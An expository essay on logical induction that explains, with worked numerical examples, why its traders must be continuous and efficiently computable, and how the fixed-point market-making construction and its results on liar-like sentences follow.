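# Why logical induction limits traders to continuous, efficiently computable strategies

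## The market, the traders and the two restrictions

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical and logical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the probabilities as prices in a market, and they count the prices as good if no trader of a certain kind can make unlimited profit at limited risk. These traders work under two restrictions. Their orders must vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in a price never causes a sudden change in an order, and a computer program must be able to write out each day's orders within a limit on computing time. Both restrictions need justification, because a market that withstands more traders is better, and this definition doesn't require the market to withstand the traders it excludes.

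Logical induction addresses logical uncertainty. Someone who knows exactly which program a computer is running may still be unsure of its output because they haven't had time to work it out. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and the laws of probability make an implied statement at least as probable as the statement that implies it. A reasoner who obeys those laws must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating any digits of π.

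Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability with a Dutch book argument, which shows that a bookmaker can offer anyone whose probabilities break these laws a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose them money. This standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because the bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the argument but weaken the bookmaker, so that their reasoner only has to withstand betting schemes from a limited class, the trader class. The strength of this requirement depends on which schemes the class includes.

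### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

Time is divided into days, numbered from 1. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one per day. Each list gives every sentence of some formal language a rational price between 0 and 1. If the twin prime conjecture costs 0.80 on day 30 and 0.85 on day 31, the reasoner whose beliefs the market represents has become a little more confident in it. A share of a sentence is a claim worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Traders may buy or sell any number of shares, including fractions, at the day's price. They may also sell shares they do not own, but then they owe a dollar per share if the sentence turns out to be true.

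The market receives knowledge from a deductive process, a computable procedure that reveals a growing finite set of proved sentences day by day. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and reveals on day n all the theorems with a proof of at most n characters. This process is very slow, and ideally the prices become sensible well before the proofs arrive.

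Until then, Garrabrant and colleagues value the shares using worlds. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it respects the logical connectives ("and", "or", "not" and so on) and makes true everything that the deductive process has revealed by day n. A plausible world can still make incompatible sentences true. Let ψ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 3. At the start, some plausible worlds make both φ and ψ true, because the logical form of the two sentences doesn't rule it out. Those worlds stop being plausible on the day the process reveals "not both φ and ψ". If the process later reveals φ, then every remaining plausible world makes φ true and ψ false. Both sentences are then settled, meaning that their truth values follow by propositional logic from what the process has revealed, even if it has never listed "not ψ" itself.

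### Orders written as formulas

A strategy is a rule for one day that turns prices into numbers of shares to buy or sell, with negative numbers for sales, and keeps track of the cash. If φ costs 0.40 and ψ costs 0.30, a strategy that buys 3 shares of φ and sells 2 shares of ψ spends 1.20 and receives 0.60, for a net cost of 0.60. The trade is worth 3 − 0.60 = 2.40 dollars in a world where φ is true and ψ is false, and −2 − 0.60 = −2.60 dollars in a world where ψ is true and φ is false. Every trade is worth exactly zero at the market's own prices, so a trader gains only where those prices differ from what the shares are worth in the plausible worlds.

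A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The word suggests a person at a screen who reads the prices and then decides, and the suggestion is misleading in one respect that matters for all that follows. The order of events on day n is this:

1. A program receives the number n and writes the day's strategy as a formula, in which symbols stand for prices.
2. The day's prices are set.
3. The prices take the place of the symbols, and the formula yields definite numbers of shares.

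The program finishes before the day's prices exist, but it can write "the price of φ today" into the formula as a symbol without knowing its value. A trader therefore responds to the day's prices only through the formula. Since the market is computable, a program with enough time might instead calculate the price itself, which is where the limit on computing time matters. The formula has to come before the prices because the market maker, the part of the construction that sets them, must first read the day's combined strategy and then find prices at which that strategy earns next to nothing. To do this, it needs the whole rule from prices to orders rather than a single order.

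What may the formula contain? The number of shares of each sentence has to be an expressible feature, which is a continuous function of prices built from the following parts:

- the price of any sentence on any day up to and including day n;
- rational numbers;
- addition and multiplication;
- the maximum of two quantities;
- the safe reciprocal 1/max(1, x).

Other operations can be built from these parts. Multiplication by −1 gives subtraction, the minimum of x and y is −max(−x, −y), and the absolute value of x is max(x, −x). A formula can also divide by any quantity that stays above some fixed positive number. Because the formula may refer to past days, a trader can compare prices across time. For example, the feature max(0, price of φ on day 6 − price of ψ on day 7) returns 0.3 if those prices are 0.5 and 0.2, and 0 whenever the second price is higher.

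Each part preserves continuity. Sums, products and maxima of continuous functions are continuous, and the safe reciprocal never divides by zero. Any formula that obeys the grammar is therefore continuous and needs no separate check. The grammar cannot express the rule "1 if the price is below 0.50, and 0 otherwise", because that order drops abruptly from 1 to 0 when the price reaches 0.50.

A formula may also define variables and reuse them on later lines. Garrabrant and colleagues point out in an abridged draft of August 2016 that some simple patterns would otherwise take too long to write. In repeated squaring, for example, the first line defines v₁ as a price, the second sets v₂ = v₁ · v₁, the third sets v₃ = v₂ · v₂, and so on. Without variables, the quantity on the thirtieth line would contain the symbol for the price more than 500 million times.

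Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the exact list of parts is somewhat arbitrary. They require expressible features to be continuous, to be compactly specifiable by a program in polynomial time, and to be expressive enough to pick out a variety of inefficiencies in a market. The last requirement is in tension with the other two. A grammar containing only rational numbers would meet those two, but its traders could not respond to prices.

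The definition admits only strategies written in a grammar, rather than every continuous function of the prices, because the construction of a market takes in more and more traders over time from a list that a program must be able to produce. No program can list every continuous function, since a program writes finite strings and there are more continuous functions than finite strings. The constant functions alone are as numerous as the real numbers. Admitting every program whose output varies continuously with the prices would also fail, because no general procedure can identify those programs. A program can check whether a string obeys a grammar, however, just by reading the string.

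### Exploitation and the criterion

Write Tᵢ(φ) for the number of shares of φ that a trader buys on day i, Pᵢ(φ) for the price that day, and W(φ) for the value of a share in world W, which is 1 or 0. After day n, the trader's holdings are worth

the sum, over all days i ≤ n and all sentences φ, of Tᵢ(φ) · (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)).

Collect these values for every day n and every world that is plausible on that day. A trader exploits the market if the collection has a lower bound but no upper bound. This means that the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains grow without limit.

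Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process settles the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has bought nine shares for $4.50, so in the worlds where the sentence is false its holdings are worth −$4.50, the lowest value they ever reach. From day 10 on, the holdings are worth $0.50 for each day of trading in every plausible world, so their value grows without bound and the trader exploits the market.

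Suppose instead that the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence, so the process never settles it. The same purchases at the same price no longer exploit the market. After n days, the holdings are worth +0.50n in some plausible worlds and −0.50n in others, so the trader's possible losses grow without limit even though the sentence is never refuted.

A trader can profit safely from undecided sentences by combining them. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two sentences that the axioms can't prove individually, though they do prove that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents, for a total of five dollars. Once the deductive process has shown that at least one sentence is true, the shares are together worth at least ten dollars in every plausible world, at least five more than they cost. If the market keeps offering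 those prices, the trader can exploit it by repeating the purchase. The definition of exploitation counts these gains even though the deductive process will never prove either sentence, and so will never confirm that a share of either is worth a dollar.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if some program, given the day number n, writes the trader's strategy for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process there is a computable market that meets the criterion. They also prove that any such market has many properties one would want of good reasoning. For instance, its prices converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a program can write out a sequence of theorems in polynomial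 time, one for each day, then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even when its proof is far too long for the deductive process to have found by then.

Such results are proved by describing a trader who would profit if the property failed. The simplest example uses a sentence φ and its double negation, "not not φ". The two have the same truth value in every plausible world, so any difference in price is a mistake. Let a be the price of φ and b the price of its double negation on a given day. The trader buys b − a shares of φ and a − b shares of the double negation. Both quantities are expressible features, since each is one price subtracted from the other.

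With a = 0.40 and b = 0.50, the formula gives an order for 0.1 shares of φ and −0.1 shares of its double negation. The trader pays 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04 dollars for the purchase and receives 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05 dollars from the sale, a gain of one cent. If φ is true, the holding bought pays ten cents and the holding sold costs ten cents, and if φ is false, neither pays anything. The day's trade is therefore worth exactly one cent in every plausible world, and the trader doesn't need to know what φ means. If the prices were swapped, both signs would change and the profit would be the same. When the prices are equal, the order is zero.

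In general the day's profit is (b − a)², the square of the gap. The trader never loses, so the value of its holdings never falls below zero. If the trader does not exploit the market, the sum of the squared gaps over all days must be finite, which requires the gap to shrink towards zero. A logical inductor's prices for a sentence and its double negation therefore converge to each other.

Another trader would buy one whole share of the cheaper sentence and sell one of the more expensive sentence, making ten cents where the first trader made one cent. Its order for φ jumps from +1 to −1 when the two prices cross, so its strategy is discontinuous and can't be written in the grammar.

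### One limit on orders, another on time

The two restrictions apply at different stages. The program that writes the formula must finish within the time limit. Once prices replace the symbols in the formula, the number of shares must vary continuously with those prices. A trader can satisfy either restriction while violating the other.

Each restriction excludes strategies that the other allows. A program could print the rule "buy one share of φ if its price is below 0.50, and otherwise sell one" almost instantly on any day, so no reasonable limit on computing time would exclude it. The continuity requirement does, because the order jumps from buying to selling at 0.50. A second program might, on day n, run some long calculation for 2ⁿ steps to see whether it outputs 0, and then write either "buy one share" or "sell one share" of the sentence that says it does. This order is continuous because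 it is constant whatever the prices are, but the limit on computing time excludes it because the program takes too long to decide whether to buy or sell.

Short statements of the criterion tend to mention only the second restriction, efficient computability. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, says that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit, and the abstract of the 2016 paper is worded similarly. Continuity is still required, as part of the definition of a trading strategy. The abridged draft included both conditions in its definition of "trader". In the full paper, every trader is continuous by definition, and the criterion then considers only those traders that a program can write out quickly.

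Garrabrant and colleagues require continuity because the prices depend on the trades and the trades depend on the prices. This circularity causes trouble for some sentences, such as a liar-like sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below fifty cents. If a trader's order for a sentence varies continuously with the sentence's price, then between a price at which the trader buys and a price at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither. They use a more general form of this argument to show that suitable prices always exist. They also interpret continuity as meaning that traders have only finite-precision access to the prices and do not react to a sufficiently small shift. Taken literally, this is a little too strong, because the order for b − a shares reacts to every shift, however small. Continuity guarantees only that a small enough shift makes a small difference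 to the order.

The time limit instead makes the criterion a weakened Dutch book argument, suited to a reasoner who cannot draw every logical consequence at once. Each trader's running time must be bounded by a polynomial in the day number n, but no single polynomial has to cover the whole class. A program that takes n³ steps qualifies and runs for a million steps on day 100, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰ that day and is excluded. Because the bound depends on n itself rather than on the number of digits in n, programs have longer to run as the days pass.

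The choice of polynomial time seems to be largely a matter of convenience. A trader often has to refer to its own past orders, for example to avoid overspending, and its program can recompute them all from the first day on. Doing a polynomial amount of work n times still takes polynomial time, so the trader stays within the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their framework is not tied to this choice, and that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) likewise calls polynomial time "not crucial to the definition".

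The construction needs a list of traders that a program can work through, and polynomial-time traders can be listed this way. Each entry pairs a program with a polynomial, and the list covers every such pair. On day n, the program runs on input n for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if it has not produced a valid strategy by then, the trader makes no trade that day. The list contains every efficiently computable trader and nothing else.

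## Smoothing a jump in a trader's order

Let χ be the liar-like sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.50. Suppose a trader, called the jumping trader from here on, buys one share of χ at any price below 0.50 and sells one at 0.50 or above. When it buys, χ is true, so it pays less than fifty cents for a share worth a dollar. When it sells, χ is false, so it receives at least fifty cents for a share worth nothing. It therefore makes at least fifty cents whatever the price is, but the continuity requirement excludes it because its order jumps from +1 to −1 at 0.50. A continuous trader can make the same trades at most prices, but near 0.50 it has to change gradually from buying to selling, so at some price it trades nothing. If the market sets that price, the trader makes nothing.

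### Soft thresholds

A soft threshold is a function that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a price interval of width δ, in place of a jump. For the condition "the price x is above t", Garrabrant and colleagues define it as follows:

- 0 if x is at most t;
- (x − t)/δ if x lies between t and t + δ;
- 1 if x is at least t + δ.

The definition for "x is below t" is the mirror image, with the slope between t − δ and t. In both cases the slope lies entirely on the side where the condition holds. With t = 0.50 and δ = 0.1, the function for "below 0.50" is 0.1 at a price of 0.49 and 0 at a price of 0.51. The grammar can express the function for "x is above t" as max(0, min(1, (x − t)/δ)).

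The smoothed trader's order is the soft threshold for "below 0.50" minus the soft threshold for "above 0.50", both with width 0.1. When the price x is between 0.40 and 0.60, the order is 5 − 10x shares. At lower prices the trader buys one full share, and at higher prices it sells one. At 0.46 it buys 5 − 4.6 = 0.4 shares. At 0.55 it sells 0.5 shares, because 5 − 5.5 = −0.5. At 0.50 both soft thresholds are zero, so the trader doesn't trade.

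| Price of χ | χ is | Jumping trader's order | Its profit | Smoothed trader's order | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | true | +1 | $0.60 | +1 | $0.60 |
| 0.46 | true | +1 | $0.54 | +0.4 | $0.216 |
| 0.50 | false | −1 | $0.50 | 0 | $0 |
| 0.55 | false | −1 | $0.55 | −0.5 | $0.275 |
| 0.60 | false | −1 | $0.60 | −1 | $0.60 |

The smoothed trader never loses money on χ, since it buys only at prices that make χ true and sells only at prices that make χ false. It makes a profit at every price except 0.50, where it earns nothing even though a share of χ is worthless and therefore overpriced by fifty cents.

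Smoothing usually costs a trader much less than this. To prove that the price of any sentence converges, *Logical Induction* uses a trader that would profit if the price swung back and forth forever. Suppose the price keeps falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60. A trader with jumps could buy one share below 0.40 and sell it above 0.60, gaining at least twenty cents each time. The paper's continuous trader starts buying when the price falls below 0.45 and buys at full strength at 0.40 or lower. It starts selling when the price rises above 0.55 and sells at full strength at 0.60 or higher.

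"Full strength" here means up to a total holding of one share. If the trader holds H shares, it multiplies its purchases by 1 − H and its sales by H. At a price of 0.42 the soft threshold is 0.6, so a trader with no shares buys 0.6 of a share. If the price is still 0.42 the next day, it buys 0.6 of the remaining 0.4, which is another 0.24. Its holding therefore stays between zero and one share, which limits its risk. It buys at 0.45 or less and sells at 0.55 or more, so each full swing still earns it at least ten cents. Smoothing has halved the guaranteed gain, but the total gain still grows without limit if the swings never stop.

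A swinging price has to pass through the regions where this trader trades at full strength, but nothing forces the price of χ away from 0.50.

### Prices that an order leaves in place

If the smoothed trader were the only one in the market, where would the price of χ have to be? Garrabrant and colleagues answer questions like this with a price-adjustment map. It takes a price x, adds the number of shares T(x) that the trader orders at that price, and clips the result to the interval from 0 to 1:

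F(x) = max(0, min(1, x + T(x))).

They admit that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but the map is useful because of its fixed points, the prices that F leaves unchanged.

For the jumping trader, F sends every price x below 0.50 to x + 1, which clips to 1, and every other price to x − 1, which clips to 0. A fixed point would therefore have to be 0 or 1, but F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 0, so F has none. This calculation depends only on the trader's order, not on what χ means, so a trader with the same jump in its order for the twin prime conjecture would also have a map without a fixed point.

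For the smoothed trader, F(x) = x + 5 − 10x = 5 − 9x for prices from 4/9 to 5/9, where the result lies between 0 and 1. Setting 5 − 9x equal to x gives x = 0.50. F maps prices below 4/9 to 1 and prices above 5/9 to 0, so there is no other fixed point. The market has to set the price at 0.50, where the trader abstains.

The map does not describe how prices move in time, and applying it repeatedly may never lead to a fixed point. Starting from 0.51, it gives 0.41 and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

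With a single sentence, any continuous order produces a fixed point. F(x) − x is then continuous, at least zero at x = 0 and at most zero at x = 1, so it must equal zero somewhere from 0 to 1. Continuity isn't necessary, though. A trader who buys two shares below 0.50 and one share at 0.50 or above has a jump in its order, yet F(1) = 1.

### The proof for many sentences

A strategy can trade many sentences, and its order for one can depend on the prices of all the others. Suitable prices then can't be found one sentence at a time, because changing one price may make the others unsuitable. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself leaves at least one point in place. With it they prove the Fixed Point Lemma, which says that for any strategy there are prices at which it makes no profit in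 any world.

1. Suppose the strategy for day n trades m sentences, φ₁ to φₘ. The prices of earlier days are already known, so the orders depend only on today's m prices. Write these as a point v = (v₁, …, vₘ) in the m-dimensional cube, and write Tⱼ(v) for the number of shares of φⱼ that the strategy orders at v.
2. Define the price-adjustment map F one sentence at a time: the new price of φⱼ is max(0, min(1, vⱼ + Tⱼ(v))). Clipping keeps every new price between 0 and 1, so F maps the cube to itself.
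3. F is continuous, because each Tⱼ is continuous and addition and clipping preserve continuity. This is the only step in the proof that uses the continuity of the strategy, and it is the step that fails for the jumping trader.
4. By Brouwer's theorem, F has a fixed point. Call it v*.
5. If the strategy buys φⱼ at v*, then vⱼ* + Tⱼ(v*) is greater than vⱼ*. Clipping can bring it back down to vⱼ* only if vⱼ* = 1. By the same reasoning, if the strategy sells φⱼ at v*, then vⱼ* = 0.

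At a fixed point, then, the strategy buys only at a price of one dollar, sells only at a price of zero, and doesn't trade at prices in between. Since a share is always worth at least zero and at most one dollar, Tⱼ(v*) · (W(φⱼ) − vⱼ*) is at most zero for every sentence φⱼ and every world W. The sum over all the sentences is therefore also at most zero, so the strategy makes no profit in any world.

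The trader from the earlier example buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day. Its order is +1 at every price, so the only fixed point is a price of 1, at the edge of the cube. The trader gains nothing because it pays a full dollar for a share worth a dollar.

A strategy can also have many fixed points. One example is the trader who compares a sentence φ, at price a, with its double negation, at price b, and buys whichever is priced lower. If a were less than b at a fixed point, the trader would be buying φ, so a would have to be 1, which is impossible because b is at most 1. The same reasoning rules out b less than a. When the prices are equal, the trader orders nothing, so every pair of equal prices is a fixed point. The lemma therefore guarantees that the two prices agree but does not determine their common value.

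The lemma covers every world, even implausible ones in which "1 + 1 = 2" is false, so the market maker never needs to consult the deductive process. Knowledge of logic affects prices only through the traders. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" rises to 1, it is because traders keep buying at lower prices.

### From fixed points to an algorithm

Brouwer's theorem proves that a fixed point exists without showing how to calculate one. The fixed point may also be irrational, but a market's prices must be rational. For example, a trader might order 1 − 2x² shares of some sentence at price x. The grammar allows this formula, and its only fixed point is x = 1/√2, or about 0.7071.

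Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the market maker only to approximate a fixed point. On day n, their procedure, MarketMaker, accepts any rational prices at which the day's strategy earns at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. It tries the possible lists of rational prices for the sentences the strategy trades, one by one, until a list passes. Sentences the strategy doesn't trade get a price of zero. There are infinitely many worlds, but the strategy's profit depends only on the truth values of the m sentences it trades, so MarketMaker has at most 2ᵐ cases to check for each list.

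With the order 1 − 2x², the trader sells 0.0082 shares at a price of 0.71 and could make about 0.58 cents. This is within the allowance through day 7. On day 8 the allowance falls to about 0.39 cents, so MarketMaker has to find a price closer to the one where the order is zero. A price of 0.707 leaves the trader a possible profit of about 0.009 cents, which is within the allowance through day 13.

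The proof uses continuity a second time to show that the search always ends. The strategy's profit in each world varies continuously with the prices, and so does the largest of these finitely many profits. At a fixed point the largest profit is at most zero, so it stays below 2⁻ⁿ in some region around that point. That region contains rational prices, so the search eventually reaches some of them.

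The search would fail on day 2 for the jumping trader. On day 1 the allowance is 50 cents, and a price of exactly 0.50 just passes. From day 2 on, the allowance is at most 25 cents, but at every price the trader makes at least 50 cents in some world, so the search would run forever and the market would never produce that day's prices.

MarketMaker limits a continuous trader's profit to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2⁻ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ dollars after n days. The total stays below one dollar in every world, so the trader does not exploit the market.

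### Two traders in one market

So far the market has faced one trader, but a logical inductor has to withstand every efficiently computable trader at once. Adding up their orders and giving the sum to MarketMaker works badly when one trader loses what another wins.

Suppose the smoothed trader shares the market with a steady buyer, who buys half a share of χ at any price. Between 0.40 and 0.60 their combined order is 5 − 10x + 0.5 shares, which is zero at x = 0.55. This is the only fixed point, because their combined order is to buy below 0.55 and to sell above it. At 0.55 the steady buyer buys the half share that the smoothed trader sells, so the market maker has no position.

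The price is not below 0.50, so χ is false and the half share is worth nothing. The steady buyer paid 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 dollars for it, so the steady buyer loses 27.5 cents and the smoothed trader gains 27.5 cents. Their combined profit is zero, as the Fixed Point Lemma requires.

If the same thing happens every day, with a new liar-like sentence about each day's price, the smoothed trader gains 27.5 cents a day and the steady buyer loses the same amount. If the deductive process settles each sentence within a few days, the smoothed trader's risk stays limited while its gains grow without limit, so it exploits the market. MarketMaker can't prevent this because it limits only the traders' combined profit.

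Budgets solve the problem. Suppose the steady buyer has a budget of one dollar and the smoothed trader has as much as it needs. After three days the steady buyer has lost 82.5 cents and has 17.5 cents left. On day 4 it can't afford half a share at any price x above 0.35, so it buys only 0.175/x shares. The smoothed trader sells 10x − 5 shares, and the two amounts match at a price of about 0.533. The steady buyer spends the last of its money on about a third of a share, and loses it because the day-4 sentence is also false. From day 5 on the steady buyer stops trading, the price returns to 0.50, and the smoothed trader's income stops.

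### Merging all the traders into one

In the full construction, a procedure named Budgeter imposes the budgets. Given a trader and a budget of b dollars, it leaves the trader's orders unchanged as long as they can't lose more than b dollars. If today's order would lose L dollars in a plausible world where M dollars of the budget remain, Budgeter multiplies the order by 1/max(1, L/M). If there are several plausible worlds, it uses the smallest of these factors. For example, an order that could lose 90 cents when only 60 cents remain shrinks to two thirds of its size.

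The construction needs the grammar's safe reciprocal to express this factor. L varies continuously with today's prices, and M is a positive number computed from past trades, so the reduced order is still an expressible feature. Budgeter also has an abrupt rule that sets all later orders to zero if the original trader's losses have reached b dollars in some plausible world on an earlier day. This rule doesn't make today's order jump as today's prices vary, because it depends only on past prices, which are already fixed.

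Any trader that exploits the market has a limit on its losses. If the budget is larger than that limit, Budgeter leaves the trader's trades unchanged, so at least one budgeted copy of the trader also exploits the market. Nobody can tell in advance how large the budget must be, so Garrabrant and colleagues include one copy for each whole-dollar budget.

A procedure called TradingFirm adds up all these copies. It numbers the efficiently computable traders 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so after weighting it can lose at most b · 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ dollars. Over all k and b, these losses add up to at most two dollars. If any copy has unlimited gains, a fixed fraction of them reaches the firm, and the other copies together can lose no more than those two dollars, so the firm would exploit the market too.

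MarketMaker needs a finite formula, so TradingFirm cannot give it a sum of infinitely many copies. TradingFirm therefore lets trader k start only on day k, so at most n traders are active on day n. For each active trader, a program can calculate a limit on how much the trader could have lost by then. Budgets above this limit have no effect, so the copies with those budgets all place the same order, and TradingFirm replaces them with a single term carrying their total weight. The result is a finite sum of continuous strategies, which is itself a continuous strategy.

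On each day n, TradingFirm computes the combined strategy, and MarketMaker then finds prices at which that strategy earns at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The firm therefore makes less than one dollar in total. If any efficiently computable trader exploited the market, the firm would make unlimited profits. So no such trader exploits it, and the market is a logical inductor.

The weights can also make the guarantee weak for a particular trader. The firm makes less than one dollar in total and its other copies lose at most two, so the weighted profit of any one copy is below three dollars. Before weighting, the profit of the copy of trader k with budget b is therefore below 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. With a budget of one dollar, this limit is $6,144 for trader number 10 and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars for trader number 100. Both limits are finite, as the criterion requires, but the second is too large to help estimate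 how soon the market stops losing money to that trader.

### Where the prices of liar-like sentences settle

If a full logical inductor priced liar-like sentences at exactly 0.50 every day, it would satisfy the smoothed trader, but every sentence would be false. A steady seller who sold half a share each day would then make 25 cents on each sale. If the market contained only these two traders, their orders would cancel at 0.45. The sentence would be true at that price, and the steady seller would lose 27.5 cents to the smoothed trader.

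A steady buyer therefore loses its bet if it raises the price far enough, because the sentence becomes false. A steady seller loses in the same way if it lowers the price far enough to make the sentence true. The smoothed trader profits from both as long as the price stays away from 0.50.

The Paradox Resistance theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues generalizes this. Choose a rational number p strictly between 0 and 1. For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence for which the axioms imply that χₙ is true exactly when its price on day n is below p. If the axioms are strong enough to describe computer programs, such sentences can be constructed with Gödel's technique for building sentences that refer to themselves. By the theorem, the price of χₙ on day n approaches p as n grows, in any logical inductor.

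Suppose the price of χₙ on day n, written x, is more than ε away from p on infinitely many days. A version of the smoothed trader centred on p would then exploit the market. When x is below p, the sentence is true, and each share bought will earn 1 − x, which is more than 1 − p. When x is above p, the sentence is false, and each share sold will earn x, which is more than p. Once the sentence is settled, the trader has therefore earned at least the smaller of p and 1 − p for every share it traded. With soft thresholds of width δ, it trades at least ε/δ of a share on each of those infinitely many days, or a whole share if ε is larger than δ, so its total profit grows without limit.

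This argument has one gap. The deductive process settles χₙ only once it has worked out the market's day-n price, which may take far longer than n days. Until then, the trader has lost its bet in some plausible worlds. If it kept betting while it waited, its open bets could accumulate and its possible losses might grow without limit.

In another proof, Garrabrant and colleagues deal with the same difficulty by limiting a trader to one share at stake in open bets. The trader can't always find out quickly whether a sentence is settled, so on day n it spends at most n steps checking each old bet and treats the bet as open if the check hasn't finished. It then multiplies its new order by the unused fraction of its one-share limit. This keeps the trader efficiently computable and its holdings worth at least −1 dollar in every plausible world.

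The limit slows the trader down but doesn't stop it. The market is computable, so the axioms eventually prove or refute each χₙ, and every bet closes. If the price is more than ε away from p on infinitely many days, the total number of shares traded must be infinite. If the total were finite, almost the whole limit would be free after some day, and the trader would place a sizeable order on each later day when the price is that far from p, which would make the total infinite. The trader's profits are therefore unlimited, while its losses are limited. This is impossible in a logical inductor, so the price can be more than ε away from p on only finitely many days, however small ε is.

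"Logical Induction" proves the theorem by a shorter route, using a general result called Affine Provability Induction. The result covers bundles of cash and shares whose sizes may depend continuously on the market's prices. If a bundle is worth zero in every world that agrees with the axioms, its market price approaches zero. The proof takes one dollar minus a share of χₙ and multiplies it by the soft threshold for "x is below p", with width 1/n, where x is the price of χₙ. The soft threshold is zero when x is at or above p, and when x is below p, χₙ is true, so the dollar and the share cancel. The bundle is therefore always worth zero and its price must approach zero, which is impossible if x is below p by more than ε on infinitely many days. A second bundle, with the soft threshold for "x is above p", rules out prices that stay too high.

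This proof depends on the soft thresholds. With sharp thresholds, the two bundles would show that the price is below p on only finitely many days and at or above p on only finitely many days, which is impossible for any sequence of prices.

### What "too close to tell" means

Garrabrant and colleagues say the price ends up so close to p that traders can't tell whether it is slightly above or slightly below. The traders' formulas receive the exact price, but their orders on the two sides of p are nearly the same. If χₙ has the threshold 0.50 and its price is 0.4999, the sentence is true and a share is worth about fifty cents more than it costs. But the smoothed trader buys only 0.001 shares and makes 0.05 cents. At 0.5001 the sentence is false, and the trader sells 0.001 shares for about the same profit. The jumping trader would make about fifty cents in either case.

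A narrower soft threshold earns the trader more at the same price. With a width of 0.001 instead of 0.1, a trader buys a tenth of a share at 0.4999 and makes about five cents. The market then has to come a hundred times closer to 0.50 to keep the trader's profit at 0.05 cents. For any fixed width, the order becomes negligible once the price of χₙ is close enough to p, and the price eventually gets that close.

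Traders could also ignore the price and bet on which side of p it will fall. Suppose p is 0.80, so that a share of χₙ costs about eighty cents and pays a dollar if the price is below 0.80. If the price fell below 0.80 on nine days out of ten, a trader could buy one share every day and make about ten cents a day on average. If it fell below 0.80 on only seven, a trader could make as much by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the price must look to any efficient trader 80 per cent likely to be below the threshold and 20 per cent likely to be above it. They prove a somewhat weaker claim about the frequency: the share of true sentences among χ₁ to χₙ keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0.80, though it may not stay there.

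"Logical Induction" compares the situation to a person whose friend owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that at ten o'clock tomorrow the person will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. The claim would be false if the person were confident in it and true if they doubted it, so their probability is pushed towards 80 per cent, until they can't tell which side of 80 the scanner will show.

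The theorem applies only to the price of each sentence on its own day. On day 100 the price of χ₁₀₀ may be 0.7999, which makes the sentence true. After day 100, anyone with enough computing time can compute that price, and the price of χ₁₀₀ eventually rises towards 1. Meanwhile, on day 101, the market must price a new sentence, χ₁₀₁, whose truth depends on its own price that day.

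## Jumps at yesterday's price and steeper responses to today's

On day 101, the truth of χ₁₀₀ depends on yesterday's price, which trades can no longer change. A trader whose order jumps when that price crosses 0.50 therefore doesn't make orders and prices depend on each other. The grammar still excludes this trader, because Garrabrant and colleagues require every feature to be continuous in the whole price history, including past prices.

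### Old prices are known numbers

The construction needs strategies to be continuous only in today's prices, because old prices are known numbers in the Fixed Point Lemma and only today's vary. Budgeter's rule for stopping a trader is already discontinuous in old prices, so a tiny difference in a price on day 50 can determine whether a trader is still active on day 101.

The construction therefore also works for a larger class of traders, though Garrabrant and colleagues don't state this. The larger class comes from adding a jump to the grammar. The jump equals 1 if u is less than v and 0 otherwise, where u and v may contain only prices from before today. Each stage of the construction still works with this addition.

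1. A program can check whether a string obeys the new grammar, because it only has to make sure that no jump contains one of today's prices. It can therefore list the new traders as it listed the old ones.
2. On day n, the program replaces the old prices with their values. These are rational numbers, so it can compare them exactly, and every jump becomes a 0 or a 1. What remains is an ordinary expressible feature of today's prices.
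3. Budgeter and TradingFirm work on these ordinary formulas, and their combined strategy is continuous in today's prices.
4. MarketMaker finds suitable prices for that strategy as before.

No efficiently computable trader can exploit the resulting market, even if its orders jump in response to past prices, as long as they vary continuously with today's. Such a trader does little harm because MarketMaker sets today's price after receiving the order, so the trader can't fix what it pays. Suppose a trader buys one share today whenever yesterday's price was below 0.50. If yesterday's price was 0.49, the trader orders one share whatever today's price is, and in a market with no other traders MarketMaker sets that price at or near one dollar.

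Work on forecasting games reached a similar result before logical induction. In each round of the game in *Defensive forecasting*, a player called Skeptic announces a continuous function that gives the size of Skeptic's bet at every possible forecast. A player called Forecaster then announces a probability for a yes-or-no event, and Skeptic bets against it. The function may depend on earlier rounds in any way, yet Forecaster can prevent Skeptic's capital from ever growing. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the theorem to forecasts with many components.

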